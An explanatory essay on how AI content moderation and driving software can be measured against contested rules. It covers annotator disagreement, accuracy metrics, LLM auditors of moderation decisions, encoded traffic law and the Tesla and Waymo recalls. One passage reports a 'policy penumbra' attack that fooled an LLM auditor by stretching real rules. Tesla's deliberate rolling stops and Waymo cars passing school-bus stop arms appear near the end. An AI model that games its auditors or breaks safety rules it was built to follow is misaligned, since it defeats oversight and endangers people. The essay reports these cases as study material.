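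**Reclaimed slurs** are insults that members of the targeted group have taken over as a sign of pride or friendship. Willner uses them as another example where the value is easy but sorting the posts is hard, because a moderator would need to know who is speaking and to whom. Meta's record supports him. Its rules allow slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way", but Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five such posts that the company removed anyway. In one, a drag queen in Greece used a slur about themselves in a podcast clip, and in another, a Turkish-speaking gay man did so while walking through Berlin. After the Oversight Board raised the cases, Meta decided that all five removals were errors. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns a post about derogatory words from an Instagram account on queer life in Arabic culture. Although the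 same exception covered the post throughout, Meta removed it, restored it on appeal, removed it again after another user reported it, and finally restored it again.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether people easily agree on the value itself. They recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label posts containing slurs against their own groups, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement was no higher than 0.33 on any question, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.80 counts as high.

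The researchers supplied the fact Willner thought was missing by telling people to suppose that the author belonged to the group, then asked whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech. Agreement was still only 0.17 to 0.20. The sample was small and deliberately unrepresentative, and the annotators had no training and little context. One took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. They were also saying what they wanted rather than applying a written rule. So the study is good evidence that people within a group can want different things, but weaker evidence that trained moderators could not apply Meta's exception.

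Some of the software's mistakes in the same study had nothing to do with values. The toxicity tool Perspective gave a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once a high score for attacking someone's identity, because the writer had used the British slang word for them. Most annotators saw no hate speech in the post. Better software would fix that error without anyone having to settle who may use the word.

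Feerst's case is strongest for hate speech in general. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of posts that crowdworkers labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed about 67.9% of the offensive posts and 35.5% of the normal ones. Of all the disagreement, 42.6% was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. That is less than half, but more than the third we would expect if disagreement were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, so people find this distinction especially hard to make. It is also the distinction that matters most to a service that bans hatred but tolerates rudeness.

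Better instructions only partly resolve disagreement about moderation rules. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that people often agree poorly about hate speech even with detailed guidelines, and that it is especially hard to distinguish hostility to a group from criticism of a policy. If a post says "stop letting these people in", one reader may see an opinion about immigration law and another may see contempt for immigrants. A longer policy could tell both readers what to decide, but the one whose reading it rejected would probably still think the decision was wrong.

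Willner's remedy, a language model that reads the whole policy every time, would remove some of the variation between tired moderators, but it would not by itself give everyone the same standard. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), a study of online comments in English, Chinese and Malay in Singapore, found that language models used as annotators differed on how much hate there was. A company that used one model everywhere could get consistent decisions, but it would be choosing that model's reading of the rule over another's.

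Feerst and Willner are both partly right, and how much each is right depends on the subject. When Meta removes reclaimed slurs, it is mostly failing to follow a rule it has already written. But people would still disagree about the boundary between hatred and offence even if every moderator had a perfect memory.

### How much of moderation is contested?

Disagreement about marginal cases doesn't make every decision doubtful. Hart's reply to sceptics who thought it did, as summarised in notes from Pomona College, was that some applications of a law may be unclear, but most are clear enough that people follow it easily. Feerst reproduces a similar picture by the Stanford law professor Daphne Keller. Most people can tell that the content at one end is illegal and that the content at the other end is legal. Closer to the middle, it takes a lawyer to tell, and in the middle lawyers are likely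 to disagree.

Nobody seems to have measured how wide that middle is on a large platform. Meta's public reports sort removals by type of violation but don't show how often reviewers disagreed. Indirect evidence suggests that the uncontested part is very large. Luu cites a million bots removed from Twitter every day when it had 300 million users, and argues that any big site that stopped removing bots would fill up with spam and scams. The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes the same point about email in *Should AI Moderate Social Media*. Even the posts that reach human moderators are often dull and break no rule, according to Willner.

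The contested share also depends on the total it is measured against. Suppose a service receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are obvious spam and 1,000 are debatable. It removes all of the spam and half of the debatable posts. Debatable posts are then 0.1% of all posts but nearly 5% of removals. Among removals for hateful conduct alone, the share could be far higher.

The lack of an agreed standard is therefore a problem for certifying some moderation tasks and hardly any problem for others. An assessor could certify a spam filter, or a tool that finds copies of known illegal files, without waiting for people to agree about hate speech. Keeping the tasks separate would be hard, because software would have to recognise which posts are debatable. Software flagged the Pakistani speech 45 times because a call to hang officials looks like a clear violation without the context.

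An uncontested task can also rest on an earlier, contested decision. PhotoDNA is a tool that recognises copies of known images, and there is little to dispute when it finds one. But people first had to decide which images belonged in its databases. Facebook's 12 employees were sorting child abuse material to help build those databases, and they agreed about 40% of the time.

In January 2024 Meta added "tugeges" to its list of slurs, defining it as an insult to Kikuyu people in Kenya. Its software later removed a comment about Kenyan politics for containing the word, and a moderator upheld the removal on appeal. The Oversight Board then asked why the word was on the list, and in July 2025 Meta took it off and restored the comment. The software had matched the word correctly, so the removal would have counted as a success in a test of its matching.

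## How can accuracy be measured when the right answer is disputed?

An accuracy test compares a system's decisions with labels that somebody treats as correct. If the task is to remove posts that break a rule, each decision falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, removals that the labels support), true negatives (TN, posts rightly left up), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Researchers combine the four counts in several ways:

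- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of removals that were right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violations that the system removed.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of the two is low.
- Agreement = (TP + TN) / all posts, the share of decisions that match the labels.

In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, of which 100 broke a rule, these formulas give very different impressions of the same software:

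| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 86% | 60% | 0.71 | 99.5% |
| Low threshold | 31% | 90% | 0.46 | 97.9% |
| Removes nothing | undefined | 0% | 0 | 99.0% |

A system that flags nothing agrees with 99% of the labels, because violations are rare. The F1 score avoids this problem by excluding true negatives.

Agreement between two people can mislead in the same way. If two reviewers each flag 2 posts in 100, and never the same ones, they still agree on 96 posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

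kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so these two reviewers would score slightly below zero. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide to such measures, credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this combination of high agreement and low kappa. It also occurred in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), where two people judged whether AI customer-service agents had followed a written policy in 120 episodes. They agreed on 65% in the first round and 74% in the second, but kappa stayed at 0.31 because both had started to call more episodes compliant, which made them more likely to agree by chance.

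### The ceiling on agreement

None of these formulas can show whether the labels themselves are right. Suppose that 90% of posts are clear, and that a typical reviewer gives the majority's answer on 98% of them. The other 10% are disputed, and a typical reviewer gives the majority's answer on only 60% of those. A system that always gives the majority answer will match a randomly chosen reviewer this often:

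0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.942, or 94.2%

Better software can't raise this figure, because the remaining mismatches come from reviewers disagreeing with each other. The figure also doesn't show that most of the loss comes from the disputed tenth of posts, which accounts for 4 of the 5.8 percentage points. If the system gave the minority's answer to every disputed post, it would still match a random reviewer 92.2% of the time, down from 94.2%, and few people reading the headline figure would notice the difference.

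Most tests compare the system's label with the majority's instead. The first system scores 100% by that measure, and one that decides every disputed post by coin toss scores 95%.

Two randomly chosen reviewers would agree on only 91.7% of these posts. Software can therefore agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other by predicting the majority's answer. Such a result shows that the software is consistent, but not that it judges hard cases better than people do.

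*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of AI safety rules, showed each item to ten people along with the rule it might break. Individual answers matched the test's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time for responses the researchers wrote to be borderline. A language model produced the labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

### Counting the people who disagree

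*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how far published scores would fall if every rater's opinion counted instead of only the majority's. It first separates real disagreement from slips. A rater who labels the same comment differently on two occasions must have departed from their usual answer at least once. If a rater does so with probability p, the two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For one group of comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 18%.

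The researchers used such estimates to remove the noise from the votes. A comment that 6 out of 10 raters called toxic became roughly a two-to-one split. They then scored an imaginary perfect system, which always gives the majority answer, against the individual opinions that remained:

| Task | Measure | Against majority labels | Against individual opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
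| Credibility of articles | Agreement | 100% | 62.6% |
| Adult content | Agreement | 100% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Agreement | 100% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of a word | Agreement | 100% | 99.7% |

ROC AUC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen toxic example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A real toxicity model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73, almost exactly the same as the perfect system's, so by this measure further engineering could hardly have improved it.

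The perfect system, which always follows the majority of raters, had a recall of only 0.49 on toxic comments. Many of the votes for "toxic" went to comments that most raters found acceptable, and the system misses all of those votes.

The size of the fall depends on how the researchers estimate the noise. A different method put the perfect system's ROC AUC at 0.81, and the credibility test used only 50 articles. The raters were also judging toxicity in general, which leaves more room for opinion than a detailed rule does. A moderator's decision can be correct even if half the public dislikes it. Later researchers have therefore tried to settle the rule first and then test whether software applies it.

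### Software that reads the rules

Dave Willner's test of GPT-4, described in the talk that Iyer transcribed, used a written policy and measured accuracy against one expert's decisions, which the model matched more than 90% of the time. Using a single expert removes disagreement between people, so the only inconsistency left comes from the expert changing their mind.

A second expert might agree with the model less often. If this expert agrees with Willner on 80% of posts, a model that matches Willner on 90% could match the second expert on anything from 70% to 90%, depending on how often the two disagree with Willner on the same posts. Willner also did not say how many of the posts were obvious, and a score of 90% would be impressive on borderline posts but poor on a typical day's uploads.

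The expert's answers can also change. Willner recalled a case in which the model's reasoning changed his mind about the right decision. He also recommended asking a model to explain its mistakes and then rewriting the policy to prevent them. This is a sensible way to improve a policy, but an assessor would then need to test it on new posts, because it has been fitted to the old ones.

Willner went on to build a smaller model for the same job. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained on the same posts under contradictory policies. A mild insult might break a strict policy but be allowed under a permissive one, so the model could succeed only by reading the policy. In this approach, the correct label for a post depends on the policy being applied.

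For that to work, each policy has to give clear answers. The team wrote a policy, had a language model reword it, and used software to label posts under both versions. They reviewed the posts that received different labels, revised the policy, and repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. They wanted people to agree equally well on each policy, but this process tested whether software labelled posts the same way under two wordings. They also left out anything that required judging whether a claim was true or what its author intended.

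The finished model had an F1 of 0.91 on hate speech, compared with 0.87 for the much larger GPT-4o. Its F1 on harassment was 0.73, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the data or the subject caused the lower score. Their work shows that careful drafting can remove a lot of dispute from a rule. But a service that wants to stop threats can't easily leave intent out of its rules, because whether "someone should shut him up for good" is a threat depends on what the writer meant.

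A model can also score well without applying the rule in question. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models on three separate rules, about offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions. A user who asks a chatbot "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but supplies no instructions, so the question breaks the intent rule but not the instructions rule. One of the models classified it as breaking both.

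On a set of real chatbot conversations, the four models agreed with the usual safe-or-unsafe labels 90% to 94% of the time. But where the intent rule and the instructions rule required opposite answers, the models got both right in only 6% to 17% of cases. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were no longer the best available when the paper appeared. The researchers derived the correct answers from another model's ratings, but the majority view of five human annotators matched those answers 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the rule. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 70% to 83% of the time.

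*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test using images, found that human reviewers also easily misjudged cases in which a small change to one policy clause reversed the answer.

### Models against a working platform

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared models with the live moderation on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Their test, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts in four equal sets: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities.

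Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled their remaining disagreements. The models then received guidance in one of two forms. Some runs used written instructions, consisting of the definitions, Bluesky's community guidelines and a set of detailed rules. Others used examples, usually ten past decisions for each type of harm. The results for random posts were:

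| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, written instructions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, written instructions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6, written instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Bluesky flagged very few posts, but the researchers agreed with every flag. The models found far more of the harmful posts but raised many more false alarms. Compared with bare definitions, detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. For the best model, examples worked about as well as instructions but cost nearly three times as much.

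On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the models did no better than the platform, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.91. The researchers judged about 35% of the similar but unlabelled posts harmful. Gemini scored 0.83 on that set, and Bluesky scored zero only because the researchers had chosen posts it had not labelled.

The random set is the closest to everyday moderation but the weakest evidence. Only about 27 of its 1,000 posts were harmful, so a measured recall of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.8. The two annotators initially disagreed about 31 of the posts, more than the number that were harmful. Bluesky's large shortfall is unlikely to be chance, but part of it may reflect a different standard, because the rules its human moderators follow are not public and the researchers had to reconstruct them. None of the labels came from expert moderators.

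ModerationBench also shows how an overall figure can hide disagreement over disputed cases. Across the whole set, the annotators' kappa was 0.81, which researchers usually consider very good. Majumdar and colleagues then took posts on which two of the models disagreed, and two of the researchers chose the better decision or answered "both" or "neither". Their kappa was only 0.27. One post crudely insulted both Christ and the reader. One model labelled it intolerant and the other rude. One researcher preferred the first label, while the other found both acceptable. When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or harmless, the two researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

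This second task had four possible answers instead of two, so the kappas are not strictly comparable. Even so, the same team agreed about most posts but agreed far less about those on which the models gave different answers.

### Can the decision be defended?

If two answers are both acceptable, a test that recognises only one will count some good decisions as errors. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, call this the agreement trap. They work at Reddit, where volunteers moderate thousands of communities under the company's rules and each community's own. They propose checking whether a decision follows from the written rules, regardless of what the human moderator decided.

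A language model acts as the auditor. It receives the post, the rules, a record of past decisions and the proposed decision, and works through a fixed form:

1. It sets out the reasoning from the rules to the decision.
2. It cites the rule that supports the decision.
3. It rates how much weight past decisions carry.
4. It states whether the same rules could also support the opposite decision.
5. It rates the decision as robustly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible.

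One of Reddit's largest communities, r/AskReddit, bans questions that seek professional advice. Removing the question "Can I sue my landlord for keeping my deposit?" would be clearly defensible. If a user asks whether anyone else has had a landlord keep their deposit, the rule could plausibly support removing the question or leaving it up. Removing a question about favourite films under this rule would be indefensible.

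The share of decisions in the top two categories is the defensibility index. The share for which the auditor thinks the opposite decision could also be supported is the ambiguity index. O'Herlihy and Català tested the method on more than 193,000 moderation decisions that a model had made on past Reddit posts, none of which affected live posts. They report the main results for a random sample of 26,902 decisions and a second sample of 19,899 that contained extra contested cases:

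| Measure | Random sample | Contested sample |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against human decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Missed removals that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The model looked poor when compared with moderators' decisions but good when compared with the rules. When it left up a post that a moderator had removed, the auditor found support for leaving it up about four times out of five. Either the rules allowed both decisions, or the moderator had applied an unwritten norm.

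The gap of 33 to 47 percentage points overstates the difference, because F1 leaves out posts that everyone agrees to leave up, while the defensibility index counts them as successes. In the contested sample, the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, so they agreed on 66%. The gap between the index and that agreement rate is about 21 points. Like the agreement rate, the index can also be high for a system that approves everything. If 3 posts in 100 broke a rule, such a system would still make 97 defensible decisions.

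A better experiment varied only the detail of the rules. The auditor checked the same 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit three times: with the rule headings alone, with short descriptions added, and with the full text, including exceptions and examples. The ambiguity index fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then to 7.4%. For removals alone, it fell from 32% to about 10%. Brief rules therefore caused much of the apparent ambiguity. But the experiment measured what the auditor found ambiguous, and users or moderators might still read the full text differently.

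### How the auditor fails

Because one language model audits another's decisions, the audit may be biased. An auditor that simply favoured the moderating model would approve more of its decisions, which would raise defensibility. O'Herlihy and Català get this backwards in their reply to the concern, arguing that defensibility would be low. In at least one analysis of the contested sample, the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was both moderator and auditor.

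The comparison with human judgement is more persuasive. In it, 121 people rated the defensibility of 30 decisions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. That is fairly strong, but 30 decisions are too few to show how the correlation varies between subjects.

O'Herlihy and Català also tried to fool the auditor with 77 decisions that rested on false grounds. Some cited rules that did not exist, and these were easy to catch. Others stretched a real rule to cover a post outside its scope. Neither the auditor's confidence scores nor a check that the rule existed could distinguish these from genuine borderline decisions. The paper gives two inconsistent counts of how many got through, 23 and 39. In the more detailed count, all 39 were decisions to leave up posts that moderators had removed, and most relied on subjective rules. O'Herlihy and Català call stretching a rule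 in this way a "policy penumbra" attack, after Hart's term for the debatable cases around a rule. They accept that catching it would require checking what each rule means.

The auditor's verdict can also change from one run to the next. The researchers ran 100 contested cases through it 1,000 times each. In 44 of them, it rated the same decision indefensible in 10% to 90% of runs. They chose half of the cases because earlier checks found them unstable, so verdicts on everyday posts would be more consistent. But an assessor would most need this method for contested posts.

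Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that their model averaged an F1 of 0.85 on tests with custom policies, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first. The written reasoning made its decisions easier to inspect but no more accurate on average.

### Defensibility as a standard

Defensibility is attractive for certification because it doesn't require everyone to agree on one answer, and because courts already use a similar standard. An appeal court may uphold a sentence that its own judges would not have passed, because it falls within the range the law allows.

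O'Herlihy and Català suggest letting software act alone only in communities where at least 90% of its decisions are defensible and no more than 15% are ambiguous. These thresholds could become a pass mark. In their data, communities that met both conditions accounted for 78.6% of decisions. In those communities, 2.72% of decisions were indefensible, compared with 5.66% overall.

The limit on ambiguity is needed because a company could otherwise pass by writing vague rules. A rule against "harmful content", for example, would support almost any removal. In the r/AskReddit experiment, 97.4% of decisions were defensible when the auditor saw only the rules' headings, and 98.1% were when it saw the full rules. But the headings alone would have failed the ambiguity limit. O'Herlihy and Català, however, defend some vagueness, since very specific rules create loopholes and can't cover every new situation.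 A strict limit could push platforms towards rules like Facebook's old test of whether a breastfed child looked able to walk, which was easy to apply but often gave the wrong result.

A more serious objection is that two opposite decisions can both pass. Suppose a service receives 1,000 borderline jokes about each of two political parties, and its rules support either removing or keeping each one. It could remove every joke about one party and none about the other, and all 2,000 decisions would be defensible. The index would be 100%, even though users would rightly call this unfair.

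The same thing can happen without any political motive. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which equally accurate classifiers labelled the same post differently because of minor choices made during training. A joke might therefore stay up or be removed depending on which version of the software the company installed.

An assessor could address part of this problem by also testing consistency. If changing the name of the party in a joke changes the decision, the assessor can tell that something is wrong without deciding whether the joke was acceptable. But a system could be consistently too harsh, and it isn't always obvious which posts count as alike. An insult aimed at a minister may deserve different treatment from the same insult aimed at a schoolchild.

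An assessor could also publish separate results for clear and disputed posts. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2025) proposes dividing test questions by how far the annotators agreed. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for the questions on which they agreed and compares the model's answers with the spread of human opinion for the rest. In the example at the start of this section, readers would see 98% for clear posts and 60% for disputed ones, instead of 94.2% overall. They could then decide whether the software should handle disputed posts at all.

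Someone would still have to judge what is defensible, and people may not agree on that either. In ModerationBench, the two researchers also judged which model's decision had better support in the policy, and their kappa was only 0.25. The reviewers of customer-service agents had the same trouble agreeing about a different kind of policy. Both results come from pairs of people, and choosing the better-supported of two decisions is harder than ruling out an absurd one. A trained panel might do better, but nobody has yet shown that independent assessors would agree on a large set of contested posts.

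Even a perfect auditor could certify only that a company followed its own rules. Facebook's removal of the photograph of Kim Phuc would have passed such an audit, because the company's training materials required it. Restoring the photograph, as the public demanded, would have counted as an error until the rule changed.

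## Are the rules of the road any more settled?

Moderators apply rules that a company wrote and can rewrite at any time. Drivers must follow traffic law, which legislatures pass in public and courts interpret, so driving seems to have the agreed standard that moderation lacks. Some traffic law is settled, since a speed limit is a number and hardly anyone disputes what a red light means.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, calls rules like these explicit. Other rules are implicit, such as keeping a safe distance or driving cautiously where a parked lorry might hide a pedestrian. What counts as a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy, but Weast thinks the implicit rules come closest to what people mean by driving safely.

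Written law is full of such wording too. British drivers must by law be considerate to other road users. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) reports that drivers in both Britain and the United States must give way to emergency vehicles "when safe to do so". Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, imposes a more general duty to take "reasonable care". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua write in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that the meaning of reasonable care follows social norms that change over time, and that courts clarify it gradually by ruling on past accidents.

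Traffic law has what Hart called a core of clear cases and a penumbra of unclear ones. A car two metres behind another at 110 km/h is too close, and a car 200 metres behind is not. Human drivers can leave the distances in between vague, because a court will look at them only if something goes wrong, but a self-driving car's software needs a specified distance before the car sets off.

### Law and custom

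Even where the law is exact, drivers often follow a different rule. Traffic on a motorway may flow well above the limit, so a car that keeps to the limit gets in other drivers' way. Weast points out that the moves people make to create a gap when merging into dense traffic are often "provably unsafe", and that people make them all the time, mostly without crashing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the opposite policy, in which a car changes lanes only if nobody else will have to adjust. They consider it over-cautious for most societies because such a car would block traffic.

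Custom can also be stricter than the law. The British Highway Code lets drivers turn their headlights off at night on roads with street lighting, but a car that did so would alarm people. A driver with a green light has the right of way over someone running a red light, but a good driver brakes anyway. A car that followed the traffic rules perfectly could therefore still drive badly.

Traffic rules have not become easier to program as the cars have improved. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that driverless cars have repeatedly struggled with long-established traffic law, partly because a driver's duties depend on the situation and the jurisdiction.

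### A highway code that a car can query

One remedy is to translate a national code into statements that a computer can search. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) did this for Britain in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and left out those that make no sense for a driverless car, such as the rule against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. They split some of the remaining rules and ended up with 313 in Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. They call the system RoTRA, the Rules of the Road Advisor.

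A car that consults RoTRA sends it three things:

- a context, which is either standard driving or an emergency;
- its beliefs, for example that the traffic light ahead is red;
- its intentions, for example to approach that light.

Each stored rule has a context, beliefs and intentions. A rule applies if its context is the same as the car's and the car's lists include all the rule's beliefs and intentions. RoTRA returns the actions attached to every rule that applies, labelling each "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Code only advises it.

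Suppose a car drives out of a fog bank with its fog lights still on. It reports that visibility is clear, and RoTRA returns four instructions. The car must turn the fog lights off, drive with care and attention, not drive dangerously, and show consideration for others. The car can obey the first at once. The other three are as vague as they were in the printed rules, and Collenette and colleagues say that defining consideration is beyond the scope of their paper.

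Even the instruction about lights depends on a vague term. The Code requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", which generally means that drivers can't see further than 100 metres. RoTRA represents this as a single belief that the car either reports or doesn't. The manufacturer's sensing software therefore determines whether 110 metres in heavy drizzle counts before RoTRA applies the rule.

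Collenette and colleagues tested two simulated cars on a small grid of roads. One followed every recommendation, while the other, which they call "morally bankrupt", followed only those marked "must" and otherwise finished as fast as it could. Both obeyed traffic lights, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and pulled out in front of other cars when turning right, which in Britain means crossing oncoming traffic.

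They would have failed this car on a driving test, even though it was, "strictly speaking, driving legally". But elsewhere in the paper they say the same right turn violated the legal duties of care and consideration. Leaving "consideration" undefined is a problem because it makes both descriptions reasonable. They suggest using the more specific "should" rules as a stand-in for the vague duties, so that a car which leaves room for oncoming traffic counts as considerate.

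A certifier could still check a car's behaviour against RoTRA's advice without seeing the manufacturer's code. The check works only if the car's reports of its situation are true, and Collenette and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. RoTRA also doesn't resolve conflicts between rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes "rulebooks" that do this by ranking the rules, so that a car may cross a line to avoid an obstacle. It also reports that encoding an entire traffic code is so laborious that researchers often start with a small part, such as motorway driving. This work appears to continue in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), a paper on turning traffic rules into Prolog.

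### A formula for keeping a safe distance

To deal with the vague words, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that expresses one interpretation of "reasonable care" in physical terms. It starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

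The first rule becomes a minimum distance. Imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind needs a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, though less hard than the car in front. The distance is safe if both cars can come to a halt without touching:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

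Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After the response time, the rear car brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car covers 6.1 metres and reaches 20.6 m/s before it starts to brake, then needs another 53.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25.0 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 6.1 + 53.0 − 25.0 = 34.1 metres.

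A car that responds in this way whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front, provided the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by hand, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks each logical step, to prove that no collisions occur. An assessor could use a car's log to check whether it kept its distance and, if it didn't, by how much it fell short.

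But somebody still has to choose the numbers, and they matter a great deal:

| Assumptions, with both cars at 72 km/h | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Hasuo's example values | 34.1 m |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.3 | 56.5 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most, instead of 8 | 25.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² at least, instead of 4 | 16.5 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 59.1 m |

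Regulators have already made some choices of this kind. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes its values from UN Regulation 157: a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, braking at up to 6 m/s² for the car under test, and up to 7 m/s² for the other vehicle. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s and the car under test doesn't accelerate during the reaction time, the RSS formula gives a minimum following distance of 19.8 metres. A two-second gap would be 40 metres.

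Engineers can partly settle some of these numbers by measuring how quickly a car responds and how well its brakes work on a wet road. But choosing B means deciding how unlikely an emergency a car must be ready for. Weast notes that a car that always allowed for the car ahead braking like a race car would leave enormous gaps, slow the traffic and annoy everyone behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, and Weast would adjust them to local expectations.

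So RSS narrows the argument about reasonable care to a few numbers that a legislature could vote on, as it already does with speed limits. A precise rule can still be a bad one, like Facebook's walking test for breastfeeding photos. But a following distance is easier to correct, since officials can see how many rear-end crashes happen at one value and try another.

Following another car along a single lane is also the simplest case. Driving carefully near a parked lorry requires an assumption about how fast a child might run out from behind it. RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause a crash, as long as its sensors are right and the assumptions about other drivers hold. The car can still be hit, for example if it is boxed in on a three-lane motorway and a neighbouring car swerves into it.

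### Tesla's rolling stops

At an American junction with stop signs on every side, most states require each driver to come to a complete halt. Many drivers slow to walking pace instead if nobody is about. In October 2020, Tesla built this habit into Full Self-Driving (Beta), software that steered and braked while a human supervised, so the cars were at level 2 and not driverless. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing by Tesla to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists seven conditions for a "rolling stop":

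1. The driver had enabled the function.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It could see well enough.
7. Every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla had defined the unwritten rule for rolling stops more precisely than most drivers could. It was also open with customers about breaking the law that requires a full stop. According to The Drive, drivers who chose the "Average" or "Assertive" profile saw a notice that the car "may perform rolling stops".

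NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues". According to the recall filing, however, entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

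Fifteen months without a known crash is weak evidence for Musk's side, because the filing doesn't include the number of rolling stops the cars made. Everyone involved knew that the rule required a complete stop, so the dispute was over Tesla's deliberate choice to follow custom instead of the law. The regulator would not accept that choice from a manufacturer, however common rolling stops are among human drivers. Fortune (2023) reported a much larger recall the following February, of 362,758 Teslas. NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour in that recall again included failing to come to a complete stop.

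### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and drivers in both directions on an undivided road must wait. Few traffic rules are clearer or have more public support, yet Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke this one.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, traces the problem to a software release in August 2025. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, and the new version changed how it predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that were waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way, so they drove past the stop arm to clear the road.

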